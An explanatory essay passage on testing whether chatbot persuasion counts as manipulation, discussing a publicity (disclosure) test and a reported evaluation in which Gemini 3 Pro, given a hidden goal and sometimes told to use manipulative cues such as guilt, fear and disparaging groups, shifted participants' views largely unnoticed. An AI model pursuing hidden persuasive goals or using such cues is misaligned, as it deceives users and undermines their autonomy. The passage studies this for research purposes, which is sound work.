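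Applying it can still be difficult. El-Sayed and colleagues say the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", because many conversations contain both kinds of influence. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about her body. If the client exercised less after learning what the coach was doing, we could not tell whether the shame or the evidence had lost its effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing conversations that contain only one kind of influence. Judges who do not know the results could then check whether the chatbot followed the script.

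Doctors validate a new blood test for cancer by comparing its results with biopsies. If the two agree closely enough, doctors can use the blood test on people who have not had a biopsy. Similarly, if the effects of disclosure reliably distinguished messages that independent judges had classified as manipulation from those they had classified as persuasion, researchers might cautiously use disclosure to classify similar messages that nobody had judged. But the experiment could not show that the judges' definition of manipulation was correct.

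Suppose the guilt kept all its influence after disclosure. A defender of the publicity test might conclude that making people feel guilty was not manipulative, while a critic might conclude that the test had missed a clear case. Both conclusions fit the result, so choosing between them takes a moral argument about guilt.

Researchers would probably start with obvious cases, on which judges agree, but a test that works on those might fail on subtle ones. The AI judge that Akbulut and colleagues used to count manipulative cues was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples. On a harder set, made up largely of messages that an earlier version had flagged, its labels matched those of human judges only 57 per cent of the time.

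The people who labelled those harder messages may not have been a reliable standard. In a small follow-up, experts agreed slightly more with the language model than with these ordinary people, but both levels of agreement were close to chance. A disclosure experiment based on such labels could fail because the labels were wrong, even if the publicity test were sound.

### Measuring manipulative cues and changed minds separately

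In a March 2026 evaluation for Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The tests covered public policy, investment and health, and the researchers looked for eight manipulative cues.

Both versions of the chatbot had a hidden goal. One had instructions to use specific manipulative cues. The other had only a side to argue for and instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group read cards that also favoured one side.

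| Public policy results | Replies with a manipulative cue | Opponents who changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Told to use manipulative cues | 30.3% | 49% |
| Given only a hidden goal | 8.8% | 46% |
| One-sided cards, no chatbot | Not measured | 31% |

When told to manipulate, the chatbot used cues in more than three times as many replies but changed only slightly more minds. Compared with the cards, the odds that an opponent would change sides were 2.10 times as high with the chatbot given these instructions and 1.83 times as high with the chatbot not given them. The two versions did not differ significantly, but a rough 95 per cent interval for the 3-point gap runs from 3 points in favour of the less manipulative version to 9 points in favour of the other, so the extra cues may have had a modest effect.

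The cards also presented a case for one side, so they are not a neutral baseline. Subtracting their 31 per cent would show how much more persuasive the chatbot was than the cards, not its full influence. Calculating a survival ratio would require a group that had a neutral conversation instead.

Individual cues were also inconsistently related to persuasion. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it cast doubt on the people and institutions around them or disparaged other groups. These correlations do not show that a cue caused a change, and some could be due to chance because Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

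The instructions to manipulate made a clearer difference on other subjects. On investment, 49 per cent of people who already leaned towards the chatbot's choice moved much further towards it when the chatbot had those instructions, compared with 42 per cent when it did not. On health, 55 per cent of people who had preferred the other supplement switched to the chatbot's choice with the instructions, compared with 41 per cent without them. But the researchers counted cues only in the public policy conversations, because they had checked their AI judge only on that subject. We therefore cannot tell whether more frequent cues explain these differences.

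Participants barely noticed the extra cues in the policy conversations. They rated the chatbot's balance and objectivity at 3.50 out of 5 when it had instructions to manipulate and 3.70 when it did not, and found it almost equally helpful. Many of them would therefore have learned something new from a disclosure.

Adding disclosure to this evaluation could show whether the two versions changed minds in different ways. Suppose telling people the chatbot's goal and method reduced the share who changed sides from 49 to 36 per cent with the manipulative version and from 46 to 44 per cent with the other. Although the two versions were almost equally persuasive without disclosure, the manipulative version's influence would depend much more on people not knowing what it was doing. If both shares fell by 10 points, disclosure would not have distinguished the versions.

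To detect a 10-point difference between the two reductions, such a test would need about 780 people per group who started out opposed to the chatbot's position. Fewer than half of the original study's participants did, so the researchers would have to recruit about 1,750 per group, compared with the roughly 1,200 they had for public policy.

The less manipulative version would also need changes to represent legitimate persuasion. It had a hidden goal, argued for only one side, and used a manipulative cue in almost one in eleven replies. A better comparison would be a chatbot that gave accurate and balanced evidence, with judges checking its transcripts for manipulative cues.

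Researchers could also assign each cue at random instead of letting the chatbot decide when to use it. One version of the chatbot might blame a policy problem on an unpopular group, while another made the same case without blaming anyone. If blaming the group changed as many minds among people who had first read what the chatbot would do as among people who hadn't, it would still count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition but would pass the publicity test.
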